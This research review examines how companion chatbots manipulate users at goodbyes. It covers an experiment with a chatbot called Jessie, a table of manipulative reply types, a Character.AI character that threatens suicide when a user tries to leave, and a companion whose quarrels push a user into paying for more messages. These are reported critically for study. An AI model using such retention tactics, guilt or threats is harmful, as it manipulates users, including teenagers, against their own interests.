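De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

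| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
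| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer than the plain farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, evidently refers to the number of messages. The largest increase in time was about 80 seconds. A single delay of that length is trivial, but the delays could matter to a teenager who is trying to go to sleep and gets another reply meant to keep them talking after each goodbye.

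The researchers' analysis points to curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, as the reasons people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of these, people repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, they were polite about it, and one participant told Jessie to take care of herself. About a third of those whose arm Jessie "grabbed" objected, with replies such as "Are you threatening me?"

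When users said goodbye, the most effective way for a chatbot to keep them talking was to hint that it had one more thing to say. Only 4% of the people who answered this hint reacted negatively, and a ban on threats and guilt would not cover it. In a later experiment, manipulative goodbyes also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, and clingy and coercive language had the strongest effect. A company that cared only about its figures might therefore drop the pleading and keep the hints.

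Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) reports that people who perceived an intention to manipulate them were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. A parent or teacher could therefore help a teenager by explaining the manipulation, although the experiments included only adults.

Guilt made no measurable difference in the Jessie experiment, but this is weak evidence about real companions because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to require a closer relationship, and some Reddit users did feel guilty about leaving.

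### Companions that resist a break-up

Ending a relationship with a chatbot can be harder than ending a single conversation. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study tried to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. The character came from a book in which he had a mental illness, so the model may have been following his description, but the company's filters should still have caught the threat.

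Most of the pressure was milder. Companions ended almost every reply with a question, so conversations had no natural stopping point. One companion asked a student to come back after studying and report on the day. A Replika user who had decided to delete the app began to doubt her decision during the farewell conversation. Her companion had earlier encouraged her to go out and talk to people, but added that she would always have it until then.

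Quarrels could also make money for the app's company. One participant's companion would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The extra messages used up her free daily allowance, and she then had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker recommend that companion chatbots accept a break-up gracefully, let the user set the level of intimacy, and stop ending every reply with a question. Their study of 16 people can't show how common these problems are. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and people with dramatic stories are more likely to post. The evidence doesn't depend entirely on memory, though, because it includes shared chat extracts.

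### Time limits and ended conversations

No published study seems to have directly tested what happens when a chatbot ends a conversation itself or a time limit cuts it off. Character.AI introduced daily limits for teenagers just before it banned them from open-ended chat, so the effects of the two changes would be hard to separate.

Related studies offer only indirect evidence about how teenagers receive a chatbot's goodbye. After the chatbot Jessie said a plain farewell, people left within 16 seconds on average, so a friendly goodbye doesn't seem to keep adults in a conversation they are ready to end. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used warmer chatbots were sadder when conversations ended. *"Death" of a Chatbot* linked closure to endings that users chose and knew to be final. A nightly limit is neither chosen nor final, because the company imposes it and the character returns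 in the morning.

When a limit takes effect within a conversation probably matters too. A limit that interrupts a user describing a bad day could resemble the abrupt refusal that worries Ni and Yang. A ten-minute warning would let the user finish, and the character could end the scene. A company would still need an exception for a user in crisis, who should get help from a person before the app shuts them out.

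Researchers could fairly easily compare these endings by randomly assigning adult volunteers to a sudden cut-off, a warning, or a warning followed by a closing scene, all at the same hour. They would then record when people went to sleep, how they felt the next day, and whether they opened another app. If the results were reassuring, a trial with teenagers could follow, with their parents' permission. That trial should also set in advance what the character says last, since a plea to stay could undo much of the benefit of the limit.
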